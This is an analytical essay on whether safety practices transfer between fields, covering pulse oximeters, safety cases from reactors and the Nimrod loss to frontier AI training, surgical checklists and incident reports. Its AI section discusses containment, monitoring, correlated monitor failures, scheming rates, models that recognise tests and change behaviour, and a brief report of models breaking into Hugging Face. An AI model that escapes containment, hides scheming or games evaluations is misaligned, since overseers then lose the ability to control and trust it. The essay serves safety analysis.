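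The accidents were rare to begin with, and Islam and Auerbach note that the fall in their frequency was not statistically significant. The period after the standards makes up a little over a quarter of the 13 years. By a rough calculation, if accidents had been equally likely throughout, about three would be expected in that period, and chance alone would leave one or none there about 16% of the time. There was also no comparison group, so better drugs or training could have produced the same result.

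National and international figures have the opposite problem. They contain plenty of deaths, but most of the fall came too early for the monitoring standards to explain it. In rich countries, anaesthetic deaths per million dropped from 357 before 1970 to 32 in the 1980s and 25 in 2000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Deaths Related to Anesthesia in Developing Countries Remain High*. The first drop, of about 91%, came when the standards were new or did not yet exist, and the rate fell a further 22% afterwards. Other studies show a larger fall that the standards could explain. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* (Burn, Chilton and colleagues, 2014) cites a fall of 64% in rich countries since the 1980s, but adds that studies of this kind can't separate the effect of monitors from that of other changes over the same years.

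Poorer countries might seem to offer a comparison group, since many of their operating theatres had no oximeter. Becker's gives their death rate as 101 per million in the 1980s and 141 by 2000. Putting these figures into the difference-in-differences formula gives

$$E = (25 - 32) - (141 - 101) = -47 \text{ per million},$$

which looks like a large benefit. But it is hard to believe that deaths in rich and poor countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, because the poorer countries also lacked drugs and trained staff, and the hospitals that happened to publish figures changed from one decade to the next.

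Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist in New York, made the sharpest challenge to the success story in *Anesthesia safety: model or myth?* (2002), which reviewed death rates published since 1966. The estimates ran from one death in 1,388 anaesthetics to one in 85,708, largely because researchers defined an anaesthetic death differently. Some counted only deaths on the operating table, and others counted any death within 30 days. In two hospital networks where colleagues had reviewed every death between 1992 and 1999, Lagasse found that an anaesthetist's error had contributed to 14 deaths in about 184,000 anaesthetics, or one in 13,000, which is about 15 times the claimed rate of one in 200,000. He concluded that the evidence did not support the claimed fall in the death rate, and that the rate had been roughly stable for years.

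Lagasse also looked for the source of the Institute of Medicine's figure and found only one study with a rate as low as one in 200,000. That study counted only relatively healthy patients who died during the operation from anaesthesia alone, a description that fits Eichhorn's Harvard series. If that series was the source, the Institute compared a broad definition of anaesthetic death with a very narrow one, and its figure for the current, lower death rate came mostly from years before the standards.

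Cooper and Gaba replied in the same journal with *No Myth* (2002), whose title calls anaesthesia a model for "addressing" patient safety. That claim is about how a profession tackles a problem, and it can be true even if nobody knows the death rate. They accepted that sicker patients still needed safer care, and Gaba had already written in 2000 that the extent of the improvement and the reasons for it were open to debate. The two sides were therefore closer than their titles suggest. Lagasse credited anaesthetists with many advances in safety and complained mainly that nobody had measured the results properly.

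In more recent Australian data, the death rate varies more than fivefold depending on how an anaesthetic death is defined. ANZCA's *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), a report from the Australian and New Zealand professional college, covers about 10.5 million anaesthetics between 2018 and 2020. Review committees judged that anaesthesia had played some part in 164 deaths, or one in 64,000 anaesthetics, and was wholly responsible for only 30, or one in 350,000. The APSF now estimates the risk at one in 100,000 to 200,000, and says it has fallen tenfold since the 1970s.

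The broader Australian rate has hardly moved since 2000, when it was about one in 56,000. Anaesthesia could still have become safer if surgeons are now operating on frailer people, which safer anaesthesia allows. More than four-fifths of those who died were over 70. Among patients in good or fair health, deaths fell from 18 in about 6 million anaesthetics in 2003–05 to 7 in about 10.5 million, although different states supplied figures in the two periods. ANZCA also reports that none of the 30 deaths due wholly to anaesthesia came from a failure to manage the patient's airway, once a prominent cause. Half came from patients inhaling their stomach contents, and most of the rest from severe allergic reactions. An oximeter can reveal these events but can't prevent them. The college credits training and better airway equipment for the fall in airway deaths, which happened long after monitors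 had become routine.

### The trial of 20,802 patients

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties because chance decides which patients get the new device, so other differences between the groups should balance out. In a pulse oximetry trial published in 1993, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or go without, and compared what happened during and after surgery.

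Anaesthetists found hypoxaemia, meaning too little oxygen in the blood, in 7.9% of patients who had an oximeter and 0.4% of those who didn't. *A proposal to make the pulse oximetry as omnipresent as thermometry* (Singh, Kataria and colleagues, 2020) puts the difference at about 19 times. The patients without oximeters were presumably short of oxygen about as often, without anyone noticing. Anaesthetists reported changing a patient's treatment because of the oximeter in up to 17% of cases, and fewer patients in the oximeter group had signs that the heart muscle was short of blood. But the two groups had similar rates of complications after surgery and of death in hospital.

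It would be a mistake to conclude from this that oximeters save nobody. Deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that a trial of 20,802 patients had almost no chance of detecting a change in them. Suppose that one patient in 10,000 dies of the anaesthetic without an oximeter and that the device halves the risk to one in 20,000. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is

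$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two death rates. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With $p_1 = 0.0001$ and $p_2 = 0.00005$,

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.00015}{0.0000000025} \approx 470{,}000.$$

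The trial would need about 470,000 patients in each arm, 45 times as many as Moller's team enrolled. At that size one would expect about 47 anaesthetic deaths without oximeters and 24 with them. Moller's trial had some 10,400 patients in each arm, so one would expect a single anaesthetic death in the group without oximeters. The researchers counted deaths from all causes, which are much more common, but most of these have nothing to do with oxygen during surgery and would hide any difference the oximeter made. Jubran reports that even to detect a difference in complications, the trial would have needed 23 times as many patients.

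Further gains become harder to prove as anaesthesia becomes safer. For rare deaths, the formula for the number of patients needed in each arm to detect a halving of the death rate reduces to $n \approx 47/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the current rate. At the Australian rate of one in 64,000, a trial would need about 3 million patients in each arm. It would have to enrol everyone given an anaesthetic in the reporting states over about 20 months.

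### Adoption without proof

Anaesthetists adopted the monitors anyway. The ASA issued its standards on what Islam and Auerbach call "speculative evidence", and few clinicians doubted their merit. In the trial, 94% of the anaesthetists found the oximeter helpful in guiding their work.

Their confidence was reasonable given what they could see. An anaesthetist whose oximeter reading drops to 85% checks the tube, finds a loose hose, reconnects it, and sees the reading recover within half a minute. The same person sees the fault, the warning and the repair, and already knows that a lack of oxygen kills. A safety induction on a building site gives no such feedback. The anaesthetist still can't tell whether the patient would have died, and the trial shows that many drops in oxygen do no lasting harm. But the reading gives the anaesthetist a reason to keep using the device and acting on it without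 waiting for data on deaths.

According to Gaba, the foundation also held that when a practice is disputed, the default should be whichever policy seems safer on its face, and anyone who wants to depart from it has to show that the alternative is equally safe. Under this rule, an inconclusive trial would not justify removing a monitor. The foundation applied the rule to surgery in doctors' private offices, arguing that an office should have the same equipment, staff and emergency backup as a hospital until somebody showed that patients were just as safe without them.

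Anaesthetists lost most of their chance to find out whether oximeters improve outcomes, because no comparison group remains once every hospital in a country uses oximeters and doctors consider it negligent to go without them. Islam and Auerbach expect that no future study will be able to test anaesthesia without standard monitoring.

Countries that still have to choose what to buy face a different decision. Burn and colleagues cite an estimate that 51% to 70% of operating theatres in low-income countries had no oximeter. No trial could show how many anaesthetic deaths the device prevents, so they assumed 10% and tested values from 2% to 50%. A hand-held oximeter cost $250, so by a common standard for health spending it would be worth buying in a typical low-income country if it prevented 1.7% of these deaths. Weak evidence can justify using a device that is this cheap and almost harmless.

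The same reasoning is much riskier when a practice can do harm. Islam and Auerbach compare the oximeter with the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube threaded through the heart of a critically ill patient to measure pressure and blood flow. The catheter also gives a prompt reading, and doctors found its value just as obvious. But it can injure the patient, and studies had not established that it improved survival. Even harmless monitors can wear down staff attention if they sound too often. In one intensive care study they cite, an alarm went off every 37 minutes, and 72% of the alarms gave staff no reason to change anything.

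## Fit with the hazard: safety cases from nuclear plants to AI training

The pulse oximeter suited anaesthesia because anaesthetists already knew how a lack of oxygen harms patients, and because human bodies respond to it in much the same way from one operation to the next. A safety practice fits a field when it targets a known mechanism of harm in a process stable enough to intervene in. Safety cases, which are written safety arguments, fitted the hazards of reactors and oil platforms fairly well, but they fit some hazards of AI training much better than others.

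### Moving a practice between industries

Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, give three principles for anyone carrying a practice from one industry to another:

1. Understand how the two settings differ in their work, structure and circumstances.
2. Look for the culture and organisation that supported the practice where it came from.
3. Adapt the practice and partly reinvent it, instead of installing a ready-made tool.

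One example is the minimum equipment list, which airlines use to decide whether an aircraft with a broken part may take off. The list can run to more than 400 pages. For each fault, it sets out which other equipment must be working and what the crew must not do. Manufacturers can write such a list because they designed the whole aircraft and know how its parts depend on one another. A hospital would have trouble at the first step of creating one for surgery, since about a fifth of operations start with some equipment missing.

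Macrae and Stewart argue that many improvement methods have a hidden assumption that a stable process already exists. Much of healthcare developed piecemeal, so the first job is often to design one. They also warn against comparing whole industries. Monitoring an anaesthetised patient resembles watching the instruments in a nuclear control room, while a family doctor's work is closer to that of an aircraft maintenance engineer, who diagnoses faults alone and hands jobs over to others. Comparisons with AI labs need the same care, because sealing off a test environment is very different from shaping how a model behaves.

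### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts: a claim about what is safe and under what conditions; evidence, consisting of test results, calculations and records; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Take an invented fuel depot whose owner claims that a storage tank will overflow less than once in 5,000 years. About once a year, the ordinary level control fails to stop the pump. Two backup switches can then cut the power, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the switches fail independently, the expected number of overflows a year is

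$$f = d \times p_1 \times p_2 = 1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000 years, which meets the claim with room to spare. The evidence is the maintenance log for the level control and a test record for each switch. About 300 tests in a row without a failure would give 95% confidence that a switch fails no more than once in 100 attempts.

Now suppose a reviewer notices that both switches hang on the same bracket, and that one failure in ten comes from the bracket and disables them together. With $\beta = 0.1$ for the shared fraction and $p = 0.01$ for each switch,

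$$f \approx d\,[(1-\beta)^2 p^2 + \beta p] \approx 0.0011.$$

The tank will now overflow about once in 900 years, so the claim is false, even though every test record is still accurate. The argument was wrong to assume independence. A reviewer could find such a mistake in a written argument, but not in a folder of test results.

In Britain, a nuclear operator needs an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to expect a systematic search for hazards and for the ways equipment can fail. The case must also show that the operator has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit.

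The regulator expects the safety case to develop along with the plant. At the design stage it is mostly a statement of intentions, but by the time the plant operates it needs detailed analysis and evidence. It also sets operating limits and maintenance schedules for staff, and inspectors check that the operator has a way of tracking each of these through to the plant.

### From reactors to oil platforms

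Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), and Britain formalized them in 1965. They reached offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when an explosion and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators write safety cases for their installations, and regulations of 1992 required them.

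Fixed rules were not enough, according to Peter Wilkinson, who worked for the British offshore regulator in the 1990s and helped develop the new regime. Oil companies were running drilling rigs, steel platforms and floating production ships, and even platforms that looked alike usually differed in design and equipment. The technology also changed faster than officials could write rules. With a safety case, the operator analyses its own installation and the regulator challenges the analysis. Cullen also kept some fixed rules. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a rule on the use of water that backfired, when concentrating the supply where it mattered would have been much more effective.

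Safety cases therefore fit offshore oil in both respects. Engineers understood how gas leaks, ignites and spreads fire, and a platform changes little from month to month, so an analysis of it remains useful.

British railways also required safety cases, which soon attracted complaints. When Cullen investigated a fatal train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, witnesses told him that companies were hiring consultants to write the documents and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. An inspector of railways called the use of consultants "completely ineffective". Cullen's reports came out in 2001. The armed forces introduced their own safety case regime the following year, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

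### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, refuelled in mid-air before heading to its patrol area over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had a fire warning. They declared an emergency and headed for Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

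The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the causes beyond the fire itself. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined at length the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of £400,000. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation.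 The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

The hazard was well suited to a safety case. An engineer who examined the compartment could see a fuel system, a pipe hot enough to ignite a leak, and no means of putting out a fire. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the physics was simple and the warnings were on record, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004. The Nimrod loss is therefore better evidence about ritual compliance, in which people treat the safety case as a form to complete, than about whether the practice fits the hazard.

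They did so largely because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fleet with a 3% chance each year of losing an aircraft to such a fire would still have a 40% chance of getting through 30 years without one ($0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$). The risk also changed over time, since the aircraft were ageing and the RAF was flying them harder, in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

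Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who wrote them and what they tried to show:

- The services and their regulator would write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
- The documents would be short, accessible and in proportion to the risk.
- Each aircraft type would have a single case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks.
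- The name would change to "Risk Case", to remind authors that they were managing risk and not assuming safety.

The Ministry of Defence considered the new name, "risk case", but rejected it, as Feakins and colleagues note, and military aviation still uses "safety case". Other advice had more effect. Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and its manual for safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now presents the Nimrod's failings as pitfalls.

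### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, published the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. Her main objection is confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe notice the evidence that agrees with them and overlook the rest. She also said that it is hard to provide evidence that anything is safe, and that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". She contrasted these industries with the American nuclear submarine fleet, which relies on detailed rules.

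Peter Wilkinson responded to Leveson's paper in a review with the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He found no source for the accident rates and thought the published North Sea figures contradicted them. He considered the submarines a poor comparison because one navy runs a small number of similar vessels and can write rules to suit them all. He also thought she relied too heavily on the Nimrod. He largely agreed with her about confirmation bias but argued that the remedy is a strong regulator, since inspectors in Britain and Australia exist to challenge what operators write. He believed that mature regimes had already adopted most of her recommendations.

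Wilkinson is more convincing than Leveson about accident rates, because the burden was on Leveson to support such a striking claim. He is less convincing when he treats confirmation bias as a problem that experienced regulators have under control. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) still lists confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice, along with cases written after the design is finished and cases treated as paperwork. Hawkins works at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

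Neither Zotov nor Wilkinson could show how safety cases affect the number of accidents. Zotov observes that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea stopped after the regime began, but platforms, equipment and training changed over the same years, and there is no comparison group. Wilkinson accepted that disasters are too rare for counting them to be informative, and that minor injuries are a poor guide to them. The most useful study he cites is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards, and that some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Its findings on safety culture were mixed. Under the three tests, the review provides some evidence of changed behaviour, based on the perceptions of people in the industry, but no evidence of reduced harm.

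Habli and colleagues, who also work at York, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The largest study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. They point out that hardly any safety practice has better support, and that safety cases should be compared with whatever else the same money could buy, such as stricter technical standards. They want researchers to work out how a safety case might prevent an accident, step by step, and then look for those steps in real projects. Almost nobody has done this, partly because companies keep their safety cases private.

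### Safety cases for AI

The idea reached AI labs through research papers. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme. Its staff published outlines of possible cases, one arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and another that a lab's controls would hold even against a model trying to get round them. Anthropic published sketches of parts of a case for the fourth level on its own scale of model danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases. The "affirmative case" on misalignment quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* is to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how the company has reduced them to an acceptable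 level.

In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI applies the idea of a safety case to training itself, asking for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company says the rigour of aviation or nuclear safety is hard to match because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

According to 卜, a safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, staff and AI agents check the training data and fix exercises that a model could pass by cheating. Containment puts layers of security around the environment where the model runs, and people repeatedly try to break through them. Monitoring must catch every known kind of misbehaviour and alert someone in time.

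Several of OpenAI's rules address the faults that Leveson and Haddon-Cave described. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. This directly counters confirmation bias, although the dissenter also works for OpenAI. The senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case, and the company considers this in performance reviews. If staff discover something that could invalidate a case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing every run that depends on that case. The Nimrod's safety case had no such link to the aircraft's later history. OpenAI was still putting the rules into effect when it published them, so for now they show what the company intends.

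### The engineers' objection

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, also at York, published their critique in March 2026, six months before OpenAI's guidelines. They argue that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but omitted much of the method. In aviation, the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on careful engineering decisions from the first drawing onwards, and test flights are only one part of it. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers could not get it to do anything terrible.

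They also find that the field hasn't settled what counts as a hazard. Some researchers count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under that definition, it is unclear whether a model trained towards a slightly wrong goal is already a hazard or becomes one only when somebody can foresee enough deaths. Carmakers have an international standard that grades hazards and sets requirements for each grade. AI labs have no equivalent, so each lab chooses its own requirements and then argues that it has met them.

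Their alternative starts from the claim that a system will not lead to catastrophe and divides that claim by hazardous event. They work through two events, a model that deceives its developers about its goals and a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. For each, the argument covers the controls during development, at release and afterwards, and links each control to evidence. On weapons, for example, a lab would explain that it can't remove all the dangerous knowledge from its training data, describe how it trains the model to refuse, add further safeguards for requests that get through, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

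OpenAI's guidelines partly address this critique by bringing safety cases into development. But Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the next. This objection still applies to a case for one training run unless the lab connects it to the cases before and after it.

AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in older industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification holds only if the methods transfer along with the name. Their argument is weakened by an earlier paper, which Habli also co-wrote, that found little evidence that the methods work. A lab that copied the York method faithfully would adopt the best-developed version of a practice whose effect on accidents nobody has measured.

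### Which parts fit AI training

Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover argues that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and that companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Westover would rather have governments slow AI research directly while a science of risk assessment develops.

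Long (2026), a doctoral student at York, reaches a related conclusion from within safety engineering in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. An engineer begins a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system and listing the conditions in which it will operate. Long argues that with advanced AI, these steps run into unsolved scientific questions about what an agent is and how it behaves. A general-purpose model has no short list of operating conditions, because people ask it to do almost anything. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also crossed the boundary their developers had drawn.

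These objections are strong against some parts of a safety case and weak against others. The table separates the claims a lab might make.

| Claim in the case | Is the route to harm known? | What failure data exist? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't get out of its training environment | Yes, through security flaws | Real escapes, and deliberate attempts to break out | Good, but it weakens as models improve |
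| Staff will notice misbehaviour and stop it in time | Yes, for known kinds | Alert records, response times and drills | Good for known kinds |
| People can't get seriously dangerous help | Partly, since attackers adapt | Many test attacks, few serious cases | Moderate |
| The model has no harmful goals of its own | Only in outline | Tests that the model may recognise as tests | Poor |

Containment and monitoring are largely ordinary engineering. The network, its access controls and the alert system stay fairly stable while the model changes, and staff can test them repeatedly. A safety case built on them also needs no theory of the model's motives, since its central claim is that the model could not do serious damage even if it tried. But as at the fuel depot, the safeguards may not fail independently. If a lab builds two monitors from the same AI model and each misses one bad action in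 100, it can't multiply the two rates and conclude that only one in 10,000 will get past both, because the monitors will probably miss many of the same actions.

The claim about the model's own goals meets neither condition for fit. A valve in a power station can build up a test record over decades, but reinforcement learning is meant to change the model's behavior, so what is being assessed differs from week to week, and labs replace their models within months.

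Test results are also harder to interpret. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in no more than one task in a million, a lab would need to run about three million tasks that resemble real use without a single failure. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells staff to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model does this, more tests of the same kind don't help. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research cut the measured rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, which is still far from one in a million.

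The missing data also undermine the ALARP principle, which operators use to decide when to stop adding protection. Suppose a lab values avoiding a catastrophe at $1 trillion. A safeguard that lowers its probability by one in 10,000 is worth $100 million, while one that lowers it by one in 10 million is worth $100,000. A nuclear engineer can often estimate which of these reductions a new pump would come closer to providing. Nobody can do the same for a new method of alignment training, so a lab could use ALARP to justify almost any level of spending. Treating the loss as infinite makes the problem worse, since no cost would then be disproportionate, although Feakins and colleagues hope the principle will help with risks whose severity seems infinite.

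Safety cases do suit AI development better than fixed rules in one respect, because frontier models, like oil platforms, differ from one another and change faster than officials can write regulations. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that capabilities have outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now appear during development. A rule written for last year's models could easily miss these risks, whereas a lab that has to argue its own case must at least look for the hazards of the model it is about to train.

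An honest safety case for a frontier training run would therefore leave its claims about the model's goals open, much as BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open. Officials accepted the Nimrod case anyway as proof that the aircraft was safe. A lab's reviewers should instead treat the open claims as a reason to demand more of containment and monitoring, and refuse the run if those measures can't show it is safe without relying on claims about the model's goals.

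## Visible results: surgical checklists and incident reports

Even a practice that fits its hazard can decay if nobody finds out whether it works. Results are visible when someone can soon observe, independently of the paperwork, whether people follow the practice and whether it helps. A pulse oximeter makes both easy to see, because an anaesthetist sees the patient's oxygen drop and then recover after a repair. A ward manager can watch whether nurses wash their hands, but an infection appears days later and may have come from somewhere else. Medicine also borrowed checklists and incident reports from aviation, and hospitals found it much easier to count the paperwork for both than to see the results.

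### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team stops to go through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had antibiotics if the operation calls for them. Macrae and Stewart point out that other industries, such as aviation, rely on a checklist only after building teams that train together for emergencies and share standard ways of communicating, whereas hospitals often expect the checklist to create the teamwork.

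The WHO tested its surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in January 2009. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). Britain's National Health Service began a national checklist programme within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating theatre, recorded for each operation whether the team had completed all three stages. In the first half of 2013, almost all of 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance, and the lowest figure was 91.6%.

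In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), the Toronto surgeon David Urbach and four colleagues compared patients' outcomes in the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with outcomes in the three months after. The two periods covered 109,341 and 106,370 operations.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
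| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Emergency department visit within 30 days | 10.44% | 10.55% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 3.11% | 3.14% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths, according to MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, but with 101 hospitals, about five would show a significant change by chance.

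The study is strong evidence that checklists did not halve deaths, but it does little to rule out a modest benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. By the same formula used to size an oximeter trial, a study would need about 295,000 operations in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%.

### Ticked boxes or an exaggerated effect

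Lucian Leape, an American surgeon known for his work on medical error, blamed poor implementation, in which staff ticked the boxes without doing what the boxes described. Other critics suspected that hospitals had overstated their compliance, that teams had taken up the checklist grudgingly, or that three months was too short for a benefit to appear. The self-reported compliance rates, close to 100% almost everywhere, are hard to believe. On the other hand, 97 of the hospitals introduced the checklist with training or some other special effort, though this was also self-reported.

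Urbach and colleagues were struck by how few critics considered the possibility that the checklist itself did little. They argued that the early studies had exaggerated its effect:

- Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths.
- Many of the items, such as marking the site of the operation and using an oximeter, were already standard in North American hospitals.
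- The early studies compared results before and after adoption without a control group, so they could mistake a secular trend for an effect.
- Staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

A useless checklist can look effective if staff complete it less often in emergencies. Suppose a hospital performs 9,000 planned operations, in which 0.5% of patients die, and 1,000 emergency operations, in which 5% die. The overall death rate is 0.95%, with or without the checklist. Staff complete the checklist in 8,000 of the planned operations but only 200 of the emergencies. The death rate is then 0.61% among patients with a completed checklist and 2.5% among the rest. A researcher who compared the 0.61% with the old overall rate would report that the checklist had cut deaths by 36%. The Ontario study avoided this error by counting operations whether or not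 the team completed the checklist.

Later studies gave both sides evidence to cite in a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the WHO pilot, defended the checklist. Their best evidence came from Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Patients admitted without surgery had no such improvement, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation, but other parts of the programme may have contributed.

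In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but did not fall in the state's other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick replied that statewide deaths had not fallen, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme may have been improving anyway. The only randomised trial by then took place in just two hospitals, where groups started using the checklist at different times in a random order. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Staff knew who was using the checklist, and the researchers left out patients whose teams didn't comply.

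Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be impossible to separate from that of the training around it. They also say that England's early mandate, which came without practical support, led to very high rates of documentation but patchy use. Both sides could therefore agree that requiring a form has little effect on its own. The later evidence makes it plausible that a checklist with serious training prevents some surgical deaths, though probably not half of them.

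Surgeons cannot easily tell from experience whether the checklist saves lives. If the small fall in deaths in Ontario was real, the checklist prevented one death in about 1,700 operations. A surgeon who operated 300 times a year would wait more than five years, on average, for one prevented death, and would have no way of recognising it. Ontario's ministry received compliance figures every six months, but they came from the people whose compliance it wanted to check.

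An observer in the operating theatre could have seen much more, such as whether everyone stopped and listened, or whether a junior nurse raised a concern, and could have reported it the same day. In South Carolina, staff at hospitals that completed the programme reported better communication, and hospitals with larger improvements in teamwork had larger falls in deaths. This link doesn't prove that better communication saved patients, but managers can check communication before there are enough deaths to measure a change.

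### Two million incident reports a year

In industries such as nuclear power, an incident report usually leads to an investigation. Trained, full-time investigators work out what went wrong, separately from any effort to assign blame, and typically recommend strong remedies such as redesigned equipment. Macrae and Stewart argue that healthcare lost much of this when it copied incident reporting from aviation. Hospitals had few expert investigators, investigations became mixed up with assigning blame, and the remedies were often weak.

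English acute hospitals filed 66,931 incident reports with the national system between 2003 and 2005 and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* By 2019 the system was collecting more than two million reports a year from the whole health service. At an hour each, reading and following up these reports would take about 1,250 people working full time. Macrae and Stewart write that reporting had "almost become an end in itself".

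Everyone could see the number of reports, but they couldn't tell from it whether patients were safer. Reports may increase because there are more accidents or because staff have become more willing to admit them. A hospital that punished nurses for reporting would soon receive fewer reports, even if just as many accidents happened. Hospitals could measure safety better by checking whether each serious report led to a repair and whether the same accident happened again.

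England moved in that direction in April 2017, when it created a national body to investigate serious risks across the health service. The body is modelled on rail, shipping and air accident investigators. It is independent of the rest of the health service and uses what it learns only to improve safety. Macrae helped design its work and Stewart was its medical director, so both had a stake in the argument that investigations matter more than collecting reports.

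### Counting the same infections differently

Measuring harm directly might avoid the problems of voluntary reports. An English safety programme tried this by requiring intensive care units to submit monthly figures on bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. In *What Counts?*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) studied how staff produced these figures. The researchers spent about 855 hours observing work in 17 units and conducted 122 interviews.

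They found that the units were counting different things. Staff disagreed about which patients to include and how to apply the definition of an infection. Their habits in sending blood samples to the laboratory also differed, as did the laboratories' techniques. Suppose two units each have ten infections in a year. One tests every patient with a fever and finds nine, while the other tests only the sickest patients and finds five. The second unit appears almost twice as safe, mainly because it tests fewer patients.

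Dixon-Woods and colleagues saw little deliberate cheating and called the variation "largely artless rather than artful". Stricter penalties for false figures would therefore not have fixed most of the problem. They could also have made it worse by giving staff a reason to resolve every doubtful case in their own favour. *Lining Up* (2013), the Health Foundation's summary of the research for policymakers, advised caution about tying rewards or penalties to such figures.

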